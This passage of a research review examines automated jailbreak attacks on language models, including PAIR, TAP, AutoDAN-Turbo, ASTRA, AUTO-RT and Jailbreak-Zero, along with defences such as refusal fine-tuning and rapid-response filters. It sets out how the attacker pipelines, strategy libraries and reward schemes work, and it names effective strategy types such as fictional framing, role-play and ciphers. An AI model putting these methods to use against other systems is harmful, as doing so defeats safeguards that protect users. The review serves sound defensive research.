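| Scenarios added | GPT-5, PAIR | GPT-5, TAP | Claude Haiku 4.5, PAIR | Claude Haiku 4.5, TAP | Gemini 3 Flash, PAIR | Gemini 3 Flash, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.0% | 75.5% | 62.5% | 74.5% | 64.0% |
| Made up | 15.0% | 6.0% | 68.0% | 35.5% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
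| Derived from Qwen | 10.0% | 14.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| Derived from Llama | 15.5% | 12.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| Derived from Ministral | 49.0% | 22.0% | 81.5% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 56.5% |

The made-up scenarios lowered the success rate in all six columns. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all six. Peng and colleagues conclude that generic scenarios tend to add noise against well-defended models. They also observe that an attack like PAIR, which follows a single path, sometimes settles on a prompt that doesn't fit the scenario.

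In the simple model of success described earlier, a hint can hurt because it changes how the attacker divides its attempts among strategies. It helps only if the suggested strategy works better on the target than whatever the attacker would have tried instead. If the target already resists that strategy, the attempts are wasted. Deleting PAIR's examples could therefore, in principle, improve its results against a current model, if developers have trained that model to resist prompts like the ones PAIR's designers published in 2023 and 2024.

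The right suggestion can help a lot. The best of the three derived sets raised PAIR from 21.5% to 49.0% on GPT-5, but the other two made it worse. An attacker who can't tell in advance which set will suit GPT-5 shouldn't expect a gain that large.

These experiments measure the value of additional hints, because PAIR and TAP already had their own instructions, so they can't show how either would do with no hints at all. They do show that a hint can matter even when the success rate barely changes. In one test against Llama-3.1-8B, combining two scenarios raised PAIR's final success rate by only 2 points over the better of the two, which was already close to 100%, but the share of requests that succeeded on the first attempt rose by 28 points. The same may be true of TAP's simpler prompt, which left the success rate nearly unchanged but required many more queries.

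### Attackers that work through a list of strategies

Some newer attacks depend on supplied strategies more explicitly than PAIR does. Kritz and colleagues had an experienced human red-teamer persuade commercial models to help with jailbreaking, then give those models broad guidance on common techniques. The resulting attacker received one of nine strategies written by the team, such as fiction, technical framing or burying the request in legitimate detail. It planned an attack, conversed with the target and reviewed the outcome, repeating this up to ten times. It then moved on to the next strategy without any memory of the previous attempts.

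Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke GPT-4o on 93.0% of 200 HarmBench requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 91.0%. When the target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same two attackers succeeded on 24.0% and 14.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Kritz and colleagues pooled the results of five attacker models and found that the number of jailbreaks grew with the number of strategies tried. Each extra strategy also brought up to ten more attempts, so the growth could have come from the extra attempts rather than the extra strategies. To separate the two, the team would have needed a comparison attacker that made the same number of attempts with a single strategy. They also tried giving the attacker the whole list and letting it choose, which worked less well, although they give no figures. Their attackers were apparently better at carrying out an assigned strategy than at picking one.

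One of the nine entries told the attacker to pick its own strategy. This is the closest the study comes to removing the hints, but the attacker still had the broad guidance from its initial conversation with the red-teamer.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice. Its attack runs six searches in parallel, starting them with four fixed directives covering role-play, obfuscation, appeals to authority and splitting the request into parts. A separate model scores each response for whether it engages with the request and how specific, relevant and complete it is. If a response engages with the request and beats the best earlier score in its search, the attacker gets a further directive to make the answer more specific or more complete. Otherwise, the search switches to a strategy it hasn't tried. When every strategy has failed, it restarts from the best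 attempt so far.

With ten queries per request, this attack broke Qwen2.5-7B on 86% of 100 requests, compared with 76% for TAP and 57% for PAIR. The main experiments vary the stopping rule, the number of queries and the attacker model, but not the strategy directives, so they don't measure how much the directives contribute. The researchers acknowledge that a predefined set of directives may limit the attack's ability to find new strategies.

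In their tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent target, PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests within ten queries, TAP on 15% and the new attack on 19%. Deleting PAIR's examples could hardly lower a 2% success rate, so repeating the older PAIR ablation on this model would be uninformative without a much larger query budget.

### What the attacker already knows

Deleting text from a prompt doesn't change the attacker model, and the choice of model can matter more than the examples. Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna as the attacker and kept each attack's method the same.

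| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B, ten queries | Mixtral as attacker | Vicuna as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 37% |
| TAP | 76% | 32% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 25% |
| Tan and colleagues' attack | 86% | 78% |

PAIR lost 20 points, slightly more than it lost without examples in the earlier experiment, and TAP lost 44. The newest attack lost only 8. Explicit directives may leave less for the attacker to work out, or the more detailed feedback may compensate for a weaker writer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

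Kritz and colleagues found an even wider spread in success rates among attackers given the same guidance and the same nine strategies. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on nearly all of 50 requests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 20%. The older Sonnet mostly refused to take part, and GPT-4o was willing to attack but wrote poor prompts. Supplying strategies is therefore not enough, but the better attackers' advantage could come from general skill, willingness, or familiarity with jailbreaks from training.

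There are some signs that the attackers used familiar strategies. Kritz and colleagues read the attack conversations and found the attackers especially good at fictional framings of a type that has been public since the early days of commercial chatbots. They also describe Gemini as independently devising the idea of presenting a scenario as a matter of life or death. The assigned strategy may not have suggested this, but PAIR's published sample prompts already put the target under extreme personal pressure. A model trained on web text from after October 2023 could have learned the idea from those prompts or from the many papers that discuss them.

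This makes the ablations harder to interpret as attackers get newer. A large drop without the examples shows that the attacker was relying on them, but a small drop could mean that it reproduced the deleted examples from its training data. At best, the drop therefore measures how much the attacker depends on the text in its prompt. Its dependence on publicly known strategies could be much greater. Distinguishing invented strategies from memorized ones would require an attacker whose training data contained no jailbreaks, and none of these five studies used one.

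## Can attackers find strategies that nobody gave them?

Attackers can succeed when nobody tells them which strategies to use. In the most direct test, an attacker whose prompt named no strategies jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 96.0% of 200 requests, and giving it PAIR's instructions changed the result by one request. It is much less clear whether such attackers invent new strategies. They mostly report familiar ones, such as fiction and expert authority, and a strategy usually counts as new if it isn't yet on the attacker's own list.

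### Keeping a library of what worked

One approach is to let the attacker learn from its own attempts. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with 50 harmful requests and an empty strategy library, then proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker writes prompts for each request, using any strategy it can think of, and a scoring model rates the target's responses.
2. The system draws two attempts at random from the log. If one scored higher, a summarizer model compares the two prompts, decides what made the difference, and gives it a name and a short definition.
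3. The library stores this entry together with the better prompt, filed under the target's response to the weaker one.
4. When the target later gives a similar response, the attacker receives the strategies that raised the score most in that situation. If they raised it only slightly, its instructions say to avoid them and think of something else.

The attacker then goes through the 400 requests in HarmBench five times, adding to the library as it goes. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the library and test the attacker on the same 400 requests, so it has already practised on them. However, its success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

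With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests against eight models from 2023 and 2024. PAIR averaged 22.8% with the same total number of iterations. Two attacks that rely on strategies written by people also did worse than AutoDAN-Turbo. Rainbow Teaming, with eight strategies, averaged 33.1%, and PAP, with 40 persuasion techniques, averaged 11.1%. An attacker therefore doesn't need a long list of supplied strategies to achieve a high success rate, at least against these older models.

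AutoDAN-Turbo defines a strategy as any added text that leads to a higher score, which tests whether the strategy is useful, not whether it is new. The summarizer's prompt includes the names and definitions already in the library and an instruction not to duplicate them, so "new" means new to the library. Two prompts drawn at random can also differ in many ways, so the summarizer's explanation of why one scored higher is a guess until someone tests it separately. The strategy shown on the paper's first page combines expert endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. The combination may be original, but PAIR's authority-endorsement template already covered expert endorsement.

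The size of an attacker's strategy library isn't a good guide to its success rate either. Gemma-7B, a small model, collected 73 strategies and Llama-3-70B collected only 56, yet their average success rates were almost the same (56.4% and 57.7%).

Another experiment suggests that whether an attacker finds new strategies depends more on the attacker than on the target. The researchers used Llama-2-7B to build a library of 21 strategies, then gave that library to seven attackers and let each continue learning against seven targets. Llama-2-7B added no strategies against any target, while Llama-2-13B added between 3 and 6, depending on the target, and Gemini Pro added between 8 and 14. These additions had little effect on success, raising it by at most 4.9 points in any pairing of attacker and target.

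People had also found strategies that AutoDAN-Turbo apparently hadn't. The team added seven from published papers, including ciphers and pictures made of text characters. The success rate rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in three of the four pairings of attacker and target they tested. The fourth shows a gain of 8.1 points from a baseline of 73.8%, but the main results give 83.8% for the same pairing, so that gain may not be real.

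### Learning from failures as well

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that keeps three libraries of strategies. A judge scores each response from 1 to 10. Strategies that score 10 go into the effective library, other strategies that score above 5 go into the promising library with advice on improving them, and the rest go into the ineffective library with a note on what to avoid. For each new request, the attacker gets three entries from each library, chosen because their original requests were most similar to the new one. It has ten queries per request.

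All three libraries start empty, but some of the prompts contain hints. With no stored strategies to retrieve, the attacker's prompt encourages creativity without naming any approach. Once there are strategies to retrieve, a different prompt instructs the attacker to summarize what the effective ones have in common, and gives role-playing, contradictions and ambiguous instructions as examples. The prompt for the model that extracts strategies also mentions role-play and emotional appeals. In the published algorithm, every attempt adds an entry to a library, so the word "role-playing" would appear in the attacker's prompt from about the second attempt onwards. PAIR's worked examples give the attacker far more help, but role-playing is still a strategy supplied by the prompt.

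With GLM-4.5, an open model from Zhipu AI, as the attacker, ASTRA had an average success rate of 80.6% against eight targets, compared with 30.7% for PAIR. In a later test on GPT-5.1, the rates were 92.0% for ASTRA and 12.5% for PAIR. The researchers also removed parts of ASTRA one at a time and measured the average success rate against five of the targets.

| Version of ASTRA | Average success rate |
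|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9% |
| No ineffective library | 65.4% |
| No promising library | 65.3% |
| Pass or fail instead of a score from 1 to 10 | 62.1% |
| Raw logs instead of extracted strategies | 61.7% |
| No effective library | 58.6% |
| No retrieval of strategies | 48.5% |

The library clearly helps, but the last row is most relevant to whether an attacker needs a list of strategies. Without retrieval, the attacker presumably had to use the prompt that names no strategies, and it still succeeded about two thirds as often as it did with retrieval. PAIR averaged 22.7% on the same five targets, despite the advice in its prompt. PAIR's attacker was GPT-4o, which Kritz and colleagues found to be a poor writer of attack prompts, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But GPT-4o averaged 66.3% when it used the library that GLM-4.5 had built, so a weak attacker model can't account for most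 of the gap between PAIR and ASTRA.

ASTRA's test of novelty is similar to AutoDAN-Turbo's and quite generous. The extractor is supposed to treat a strategy as already known only if its underlying technique and intent are identical to those of an existing entry. ASTRA found 134 effective strategies this way. To check for redundancy, it compared the entries by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two texts match in a language model's internal representation, where 1 means identical. Merging entries with a similarity of at least 0.85 removed 26% of the effective strategies and left about 99.

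That count is probably still too high. One of the paper's examples disguises a request as fiction, and another puts it inside a harmless professional or fictional scenario. The second covers most of the first, but they could easily score as dissimilar and be counted separately because their wording differs.

### Training a model to propose strategies

An attacker can also learn through changes to its parameters. *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of Vicuna-7B. The first proposes a general strategy for rephrasing requests, and the second applies it to a particular harmful request. Reinforcement learning trains only the first copy, rewarding it for strategies that work on the target.

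The difficulty is that a well-defended target refuses nearly everything, so the proposer rarely gets a reward to learn from. AUTO-RT deals with this in two ways. It ends an attempt early, with a penalty, if the strategy is too similar to earlier ones or if the rephrased request no longer means the same thing. It also gives partial credit, using a copy of the target that the researchers have deliberately weakened by fine-tuning it on harmful responses. The reward is

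R = R(weakened copy) + R(target)

where each term is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. A strategy that works only on the weakened copy earns 1, which tells the proposer that it may be getting closer. A copy that complies with almost anything would be useless for this purpose, so the team make a series of progressively weaker copies and choose the last one before the models' responses become inconsistent, with weaker copies refusing prompts that stronger ones had answered.

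Combining early stopping with partial credit can make a large difference. Against Gemma 2 2B, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 6.15%. Adding early stopping alone raised this to 7.38%, adding partial credit alone raised it to 25.30%, and adding both raised it to 48.15%. Against Llama 3 8B, however, all four versions scored between 14.55% and 15.00%.

These figures describe the 100 best strategies out of as many as 9,000, so a typical strategy would do worse. The researchers kept the test requests separate from the training requests but picked the 100 strategies by their success on the test requests. Some of those strategies were probably lucky and would do less well on a third set of requests.

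AUTO-RT claims to find strategies from scratch, but its proposer's prompt has a place for example strategies and gives "Use synonyms" to show how to phrase one. The copy that rephrases requests also gets examples. The ablations test early stopping and partial credit but never remove the examples, so they can't show how far the proposer moved beyond the examples it was given.

There is also some evidence that AUTO-RT's strategies stayed within a fairly narrow range. The team measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of strategies, where a lower number means more variety. AUTO-RT averaged 0.52 across 16 targets. It was more varied than AutoDAN, an earlier attack that evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm (0.86), but less varied than a collection of jailbreak templates that people had written and shared (0.36). The comparison is rough, because short descriptions of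 strategies and full templates are different kinds of text.

### Starting from a description of what is forbidden

Hu and colleagues' Jailbreak-Zero has the simplest design of the four. Its basic form has no library, no extra training and no feedback from the target. The attacker receives either a specific harmful request or a written definition of a forbidden category, such as violent crime. Its instructions say that the target has safeguards and that creative strategies may be necessary, but they don't name any strategies. The attacker has to reason about possible approaches, summarize the one it has chosen and write the prompt.

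It does this 1,000 times for each request. Two small open models then stand in for the target and each answer every prompt five times. The 30 prompts that drew the most harmful responses go to the real target, and the attack succeeds if any of them works. Hu and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had people check the successful attacks for false positives.

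The team then replaced their own instructions with PAIR's and kept the rest of the method unchanged. This is close to the experiment missing from the PAIR and TAP ablations, because it removes the strategy names as well as the examples.

| Attacker | Instructions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No strategies | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PAIR's | 99.5% | 96.5% |
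| Vicuna 13B | No strategies | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR's | 80.5% | 33.0% |

Gemma's scores are so close to 100% that better instructions could hardly have raised them. Vicuna's results against Claude are more informative. With PAIR's instructions, Vicuna succeeded on five more of the 200 requests, a gain of 2.5 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −7 to 12 points. The strategies may have helped a little or hurt slightly, but Vicuna didn't depend on them.

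The budget of 1,000 prompts may be the reason. An attacker that picks a good strategy only once in a hundred tries will still pick it about ten times, and the stand-in models help identify the prompts that work. PAIR has a much smaller budget, which may be why removing its worked examples reduced its performance more. So supplied strategies may save an attacker time without giving it anything it couldn't eventually produce by itself.

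The same study casts some doubt on the value of learning from earlier attempts. When all methods used Gemma 3 as the attacker and made the same number of attacker queries, Jailbreak-Zero broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 92.0% of requests, AutoDAN-Turbo on 37.5% and PAIR on 28.0%. The gap was much smaller against GPT-4o, where Jailbreak-Zero reached 98.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 91.0%. The query count excludes the ten trial responses that Jailbreak-Zero collects for each prompt.

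Jailbreak-Zero's success varied widely across newer targets. It succeeded on 87.5% of requests against GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 56.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against GPT-5, it succeeded on 14.0% with minimal reasoning and 23.0% with low reasoning. With medium reasoning it scored zero, and GPT-5's interface rejected most of the prompts with an error, which the researchers think came from a separate safeguard. Prompts chosen for their effect on small Llama models may not work well on GPT-5. ASTRA's 92.0% on GPT-5.1 suggests that feedback from the real target could matter more when the target is harder to break, but the two tests used different judges and model versions, so this is only a possibility.

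Jailbreak-Zero gave its attacker no strategies, but the ones the attacker came up with are not very surprising. Hu and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3.7, to name the strategy behind successful prompts. The published examples for violent crime include presenting the request as material for a novel or as historical analysis. In a sample of its reasoning, the attacker decides on a fictional scenario before seeing any response. Its instructions don't mention fiction, so the idea must have come from its training.

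Researchers disagree about which attackers work without human help. The AutoDAN-Turbo paper says its method needs no human intervention, but Hu and colleagues say it relies on human strategies and their own method doesn't.

### Do stronger attackers need fewer hints?

When attackers are given no strategies in their instructions, better models succeed more often. Vicuna 13B broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30.5% of requests, Qwen 2.5 32B on 85.0%, Mistral 24B on 86.5% and Gemma 3 27B on 96.0%. In this experiment, the choice of attacker mattered far more than the choice of instructions.

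If attackers needed fewer hints as they improved, the difference between their success rates with and without hints would shrink. Against Claude, that difference was 2.5 points for Vicuna and 0.5 for Gemma, and chance could explain both. A smaller query budget would make a better test, because attackers would have fewer tries to make up for missing hints.

In ASTRA, one attacker can use a strategy library built by another. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GLM-4.5, broke GPT-4o on 81.5% of requests with its own library and 86.0% with GLM-4.5's. GLM-4.5 itself scored 93.8%, so its library closed about a third of the gap between the two models. Most of the remaining gap presumably reflects how well each model turned the strategies into prompts, although random variation between runs could account for some of it.

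An attacker model's size alone doesn't predict much about its success. Using the same library against five targets, Qwen3-32B averaged 66.7%, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 55.2%. AutoDAN-Turbo's two main attackers also performed about equally, although one had ten times as many parameters.

Better attackers also tend to be newer, so Gemma 3, from 2025, may have been trained on more jailbreaks than Vicuna, from 2023. Separating that advantage from better reasoning would require comparing models of similar ability whose training data ended at different dates.

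### Why attackers settle on a few patterns

*Adaptive Instruction Composition* (2026) reports that attackers that search for their own strategies succeed with a narrow range of attacks. The STAR paper describes a similar problem, which it calls strategy collapse. Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors have an interest in making this criticism. How varied the attacks look also depends on how the authors choose to measure variety.

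STAR's own variety also depended on human input, since its strategies were much further apart when it started from a longer seed list.

Jailbreak-Zero also found the problem in its own attacker, and its researchers had no reason to exaggerate it. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on its successful prompts and tested it against Llama 3.1 8B. For each category of forbidden content, they grouped up to 1,000 successful prompts by topic and counted the groups.

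| Attacker | Average success rate | Topics per category |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| Fine-tuned on successful prompts | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Fine-tuned after removing similar prompts | 52.5% | 346.4 |

Training only for success more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the range of topics. Removing similar prompts from the training data nearly doubled the range and lowered the success rate by less than four points. Designers can therefore counteract the tendency to narrow, at least for topics.

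However, an attacker could score well on this measure by varying its topics while using only one strategy, such as asking about 300 different crimes, always for use in a novel. The actual attacker's strategies may also have been narrow. When the researchers used more than 3,000 training examples per category, it got worse at categories it hadn't trained on, and they concluded that it had overfitted to the strategies for the categories it had seen.

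AUTO-RT's similarity scores compare the wording of strategies, so they can rate two descriptions of the same trick as different. ASTRA's redundancy check has the same weakness. All of these measures compare an attacker's strategies only with each other, so an attacker could produce a very diverse set in which every strategy had been public for years.

### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, compared attacks across time instead. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill here is smaller than a strategy, roughly a single technique within a prompt. If they are right, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training a model on combinations of old skills, which the team also tried.

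Researchers used a language model to extract 16,901 skills from attacks in 32 papers. Many of the skills overlapped, so the researchers compressed them into a dictionary of about 397. The method resembles dictionary learning, which finds a small set of basic elements that can represent each item in a large collection by combining just a few of them. The researchers tried to rebuild attacks from after 15 August 2024 using skills from earlier attacks. Each rebuild took about five to seven skills. A language model also scored how well the skills explained each attack, and the scores rose as the dictionary grew and then levelled off.

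This is the best evidence that recent jailbreaks are less original than they seem. The cutoff matters because it keeps the dictionary from containing the attacks it is used to explain. The descriptions are also fairly short, at a few skills per attack. If later attacks had relied on wholly unfamiliar techniques, the scores should have been low regardless of the dictionary's size.

However, a broad enough vocabulary can describe almost anything. If the dictionary has an entry for hiding sensitive words, a cipher that nobody had ever used against a language model would count as old, even if no existing defence could recognize it. The more abstract the skills are, the easier it is to rebuild a later attack from them, and the less we can conclude about whether that attack is new.

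The pattern in the scores doesn't show whether attackers reuse old skills. A larger dictionary should explain more attacks if they do, but it should also score higher if the extra entries just give the scoring model more words to choose from. The scores may have levelled off because few new skills remained to be found, or because they were already near the highest that the scoring model tends to give. Language models also both extracted the skills and scored the explanations, and they may give higher scores to explanations in the kind of general terms they produce themselves.

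Some fairly simple controls would test the scoring. The researchers could give the scoring model skills selected for a different attack, or delete every skill related to ciphers and then try to explain a cipher attack. If the scores stayed high in either case, the scoring would be too lenient to support the hypothesis. The researchers could also try to rebuild ordinary persuasive writing from the same dictionary, since a method that can explain a charity appeal as easily as a jailbreak probably isn't identifying anything specific to jailbreaks.

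Even if the hypothesis is correct, attackers can still discover many new attacks by combining known skills. There are about five trillion ways to choose six skills from 397, before considering their order or the wording of the prompt. Most of these combinations are presumably useless, so an attacker has to search for one that works on a particular target.

Some recombination also comes from the attackers' instructions. ASTRA tells its attacker to incorporate the core techniques of effective strategies, and AutoDAN-Turbo encourages its attacker to combine strategies that have each raised the score. Attackers given such instructions have little reason to look for new techniques, so the fact that they recombine existing ones doesn't show that they couldn't find new ones.

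To show that an attacker had found a new technique, researchers would have to compare its strategies with techniques people already knew. AutoDAN-Turbo and ASTRA instead check new strategies against their own libraries, AUTO-RT penalizes similarity to its own earlier proposals, and Jailbreak-Zero named its strategies only after the attacks had succeeded. A more demanding test would search papers and forums from before the attacker's training cutoff and have human experts decide whether each apparent match used the same technique. Strategies with no match would be good candidates for real discoveries, even if a library of a hundred contained only two or three.

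## Does the attack still work after the known strategies are patched?

In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 to refuse several thousand published attacks, and PAIR almost stopped working against it. A framing that the researchers had found by hand still worked, so the model had real vulnerabilities that PAIR's attacker didn't find. Some newer patches work well against variations on a known strategy, but familiar strategies in fresh wording still get past many defences. The evidence for current commercial models is harder to interpret because only the developers know what they have patched.

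### Claude and role-play in 2023

An early hint came from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seemed to have patched against role-play jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 harmful requests to this model and to GPT-4, each in up to 30 versions, and labelled the replies by hand. Four of the versions were popular role-play jailbreaks from a public website. Three of these worked on GPT-4 for 50% to 75% of requests. Against Claude, two of those three never worked and the third worked for 9%.

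Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained this version of Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The model even refused a harmless control request inside one of the role-play prompts, apparently reacting more to the format than to the request.

Other strategies still worked. A prompt that combined several simple tricks, including encoded text and rules about how the model could phrase its reply, broke Claude on 84% of requests. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked. The paper calls this combined test an adaptive attack, but the prompts were fixed and nobody revised them after a refusal. On a larger set of 317 requests, the most successful role-play prompt again never worked on Claude, while two combination prompts worked on 87% and 89% of requests.

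Claude's resistance may not have come from a patch against role-play. Prompts that asked for an encyclopedia-style article, with no role-play, broke GPT-4 on 38% and 50% of requests and Claude on none. Either Anthropic's training covered more than role-play or Claude was harder to break for some other reason. Wei and colleagues had no unpatched copy of Claude for comparison, so they could only infer what the training had done.

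### Training GPT-3.5 to refuse published attacks

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, could make that comparison because they made the patch themselves. They focused on one forbidden behavior, helping a user build a bomb, because they expected a narrow problem to be easier to solve than a broad one.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into three variants. They paired each attack prompt in the training data with a fixed refusal, and mixed in many more harmless requests with ordinary answers. Some of the harmless requests were attack prompts that GPT-4 had made harmless with as few changes as possible. This was meant to stop the model from refusing anything that merely looked like a jailbreak, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done. It largely worked, as the variants refused between 2% and 4.3% of harmless test requests.

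The paper's main text lists 3,725 attack prompts from HarmBench, but according to the appendix, the first variant used only about 2,200 of them. None of the training requests were about bombs, so the variants had to apply what they had learned to a new topic.

However, the patched models didn't have to apply what they had learned to new strategies, because their training set almost certainly included PAIR's own prompts. Wang and colleagues generated the attacks with all of HarmBench's black-box methods, which include PAIR and TAP. The patched models had therefore been trained on the kind of prompt that PAIR generates, but about other crimes.

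The researchers then attacked the original model and the three variants in four ways. They replayed 321 existing bomb-related jailbreaks, ran PAIR, tried a framing they had found by hand, and used a random search that appends meaningless text and keeps whatever makes a compliant answer more likely. Random search resembles GCG but needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights.

| Model | Existing jailbreaks | PAIR | Framing found by hand | Random search |
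|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% | 100% |
| Variant 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Variant 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| Variant 3 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The team's classifier for seriously harmful replies flagged 338 of the original model's responses to PAIR and only one from the three variants combined, which was a false positive. Wang and colleagues weren't surprised, since PAIR's prompts closely resemble those in the training set.

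### Why PAIR started from only 0.38%

Chao and colleagues measured a 51% success rate for PAIR against GPT-3.5, so 0.38% looks very low for an unpatched model. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies defined success. Wang and colleagues counted a reply only if it contained accurate, specific technical detail that went well beyond Wikipedia and wasn't already in the prompt. The reply also had to be complete enough for a middle-school student to build a lethal device. Many replies that an ordinary judge would call jailbreaks fail this standard.

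The team graded replies by hand because a developer could install an automatic judge as a filter and then get a perfect score from that same judge. People can't read thousands of replies, so the researchers counted suspicious words to find the replies most likely to be harmful and graded ten for each model. They didn't count harmful replies outside that sample, so 0.38% is a lower bound.

On the strict measure alone, it would be hard to show that the patch did anything to PAIR. The team combined 31 starting prompts with 25 goals, for 775 runs. At a true success rate of 0.38% per run, 775 runs would produce about three successes on average, and none about 5% of the time. The classifier's count is far more informative. Each run was meant to stop at the first flagged response, so 338 flags would mean about 44% of runs got one. For the variants, one of 2,325 runs did.

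### What the patched model still gave away

The framing found by hand worked on the original model in all ten trials, and on the three variants in one, five and six out of ten. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the variants may not differ from one another. But across all three variants the framing worked in 12 of 30 trials, and a drop that large from ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance. Training on known attacks therefore seems to have given some protection against an unfamiliar one, but much less than it gave against PAIR.

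The protection could also be weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues adjusted the wording of this framing for each commercial model they tested, but it's unclear whether they did the same for the fine-tuned variants. If they reused the wording that suited the original model, adjusting it might raise the success rate again.

The variants rank differently against random search. The first patch had little effect on it, and it worked about half the time against the second. It failed against the third, which had done worst against the hand-found framing, but it did produce a borderline case, and the researchers suspected that more tuning would break that variant too.

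This is fairly good evidence that an attack fails once developers patch its supplied strategies. PAIR ran from scratch against each variant, with feedback, and had up to 155 prompts for each goal instead of its usual 90. The researchers had already found a framing that worked, but PAIR apparently never found it.

However, the attacker always started close to what the patched models had learned to refuse. Every run began with a PAIR or TAP prompt that had already worked on a version of GPT-3.5, and the attacker had only a few rounds to revise it. The attacker was also GPT-4o, which Kritz and colleagues found to be poor at writing attack prompts. An attacker that began with no prompt, or that kept its own library, might have moved further from the patched strategies. And because the training set covered many attacks besides PAIR, we can't tell from this experiment whether PAIR failed because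 the model had trained on similar prompts or because it had become more suspicious in general.

### When PAIR finds nothing

Another part of the same study gives a reason not to trust an attacker like this one to certify a defence. Wang and colleagues built a filter that checks a request and the model's reply against a checklist before allowing the reply through. They refined the filter as they found failures, including six successful attacks from a public challenge in which people made more than 3,000 attempts to get past it.

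The researchers also ran thousands of PAIR attacks against the filter, with up to ten steps each, and found no real failures when they graded the most suspicious results by hand. Yet one of the 321 existing jailbreaks they replayed, a human-written prompt, consistently got past the filter. Re-running an attack is usually a harder test than replaying old prompts because the attacker can adjust to the defence, but it only reveals weaknesses that the attacker can find.

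### Patches that are meant to generalize

Wang and colleagues' patch was fairly simple, and other teams have tried to build patches that cover more than the prompts used in training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no defence will stop every jailbreak, and asked how quickly a developer could block a new one after seeing a few examples.

Their benchmark contains six kinds of attack, including PAIR, encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. The developer sees as few as one successful prompt of each kind. A language model then writes 1,000 imitations per attack, covering a range of other harmful requests. In the best of five methods, the developer uses these imitations, along with harmless prompts, to fine-tune the filter that checks incoming requests. The team set the new filter's threshold so that the filter would refuse about as often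 as the old one.

With one example of each attack, this cut the average success rate by 99.6% on new prompts from the same attacks and by 93.6% on modified versions of them. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

The modified versions were still recognizably the same attacks. For PAIR, the researchers added misspellings, random characters and some translated words. For encoded requests, they switched to a different code. The patch still worked against these changes, which matters because a real attacker might well try them first. But the filter had seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would handle one it hadn't seen.

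The prompts also appear to have come from runs that the team completed beforehand, which would make this a static replay. One of the simpler methods suggests how much a static replay can overstate a defence's strength. In this method, a language model wrote text-matching rules, which can recognize only particular patterns of characters. After one example per attack, these rules cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on prompts from the same attacks, but they did noticeably worse on the modified versions. The rules evidently detected the original prompts largely by their wording. The averages also cover all six attacks, several of which use more or less fixed templates that are easier to match than an attacker model's varied prompts.

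Dabas and colleagues based a more ambitious patch on the skill dictionary discussed earlier. In Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), they trained models on harmful requests that combine several skills from the dictionary.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* tested ASCoT on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, using attacks from after the dictionary's cutoff date. It reports that ASCoT substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, while over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) stayed low. Over-refusal needs checking because a model can block attacks simply by refusing too many requests. According to the paper's project page, the trained open model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

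That comparison may partly reflect how capable the models are. A small model that complies with a harmful request often gives a vague or mistaken answer, which a judge may score as less harmful. The comparison with the same small models before training is more useful. Dabas and colleagues also found that covering more skills mattered and that adding more data alone wasn't enough. Similarly, GPT-3.5 remained open to other approaches after training on several thousand examples from a limited set of attacks.

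The later attacks were "unseen" only in the sense that they were new to the model. The researchers say these attacks consisted largely of skills already in the dictionary. The model's success against them supports the idea that a developer can prepare for recombinations of known skills. An attack that depended on a technique missing from the dictionary would be a harder test, and the publication dates don't guarantee that any of the later attacks used one.

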